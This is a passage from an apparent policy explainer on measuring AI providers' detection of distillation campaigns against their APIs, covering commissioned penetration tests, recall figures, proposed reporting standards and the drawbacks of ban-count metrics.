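The most direct way to measure recall is to run a known number of test campaigns. CNAS suggests that an industry forum could commission white-hat penetration testing, in which security experts are hired to attack a company's systems with its permission. Its aim is to improve defences, and it does not call for public results, but the same tests could measure detection. If the testers ran 200 small imitation campaigns and the provider found 130, its recall on campaigns of that kind would be 65 per cent. The testers could also record how long each detection took and how quickly they regained access after a ban.

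The result would depend on how well the testers imitated real distillers. A team that used only simple templates would overstate the provider's effectiveness, and one with an unlimited budget might understate it. No such test could measure how many labs buy old transcripts from resellers, because these labs send no requests to the provider.

To study the effect on Chinese models, CNAS recommends more controlled distillation experiments, closer study of what Chinese developers say about the practice, and more mapping of the reseller market like Qian's. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns repeatedly. These assessments could reveal a trend if the department used the same definitions each time, which providers have not done so far. Interconnects asks only that leading AI companies explain why their APIs are so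 hard to secure.

None of these proposals sets out a standard report for providers. A useful one would cover a fixed three-month period, define what counts as an exchange, and separate new traffic from old traffic that was only recently discovered. It would also give the median time from a campaign's first request to a ban, the share of bans reversed on appeal, and the results of any outside test. Most of these figures would do little to help a distiller avoid detection.

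Ban totals would be a poor main measure of effectiveness. Uren's newsletter reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned organisations against judging their security teams by bad metrics, because staff then rush through alerts instead of protecting the network. An anti-distillation team that had to show more bans each quarter could close accounts one at a time, and would have less reason to spend two weeks tracing the whole network behind them.
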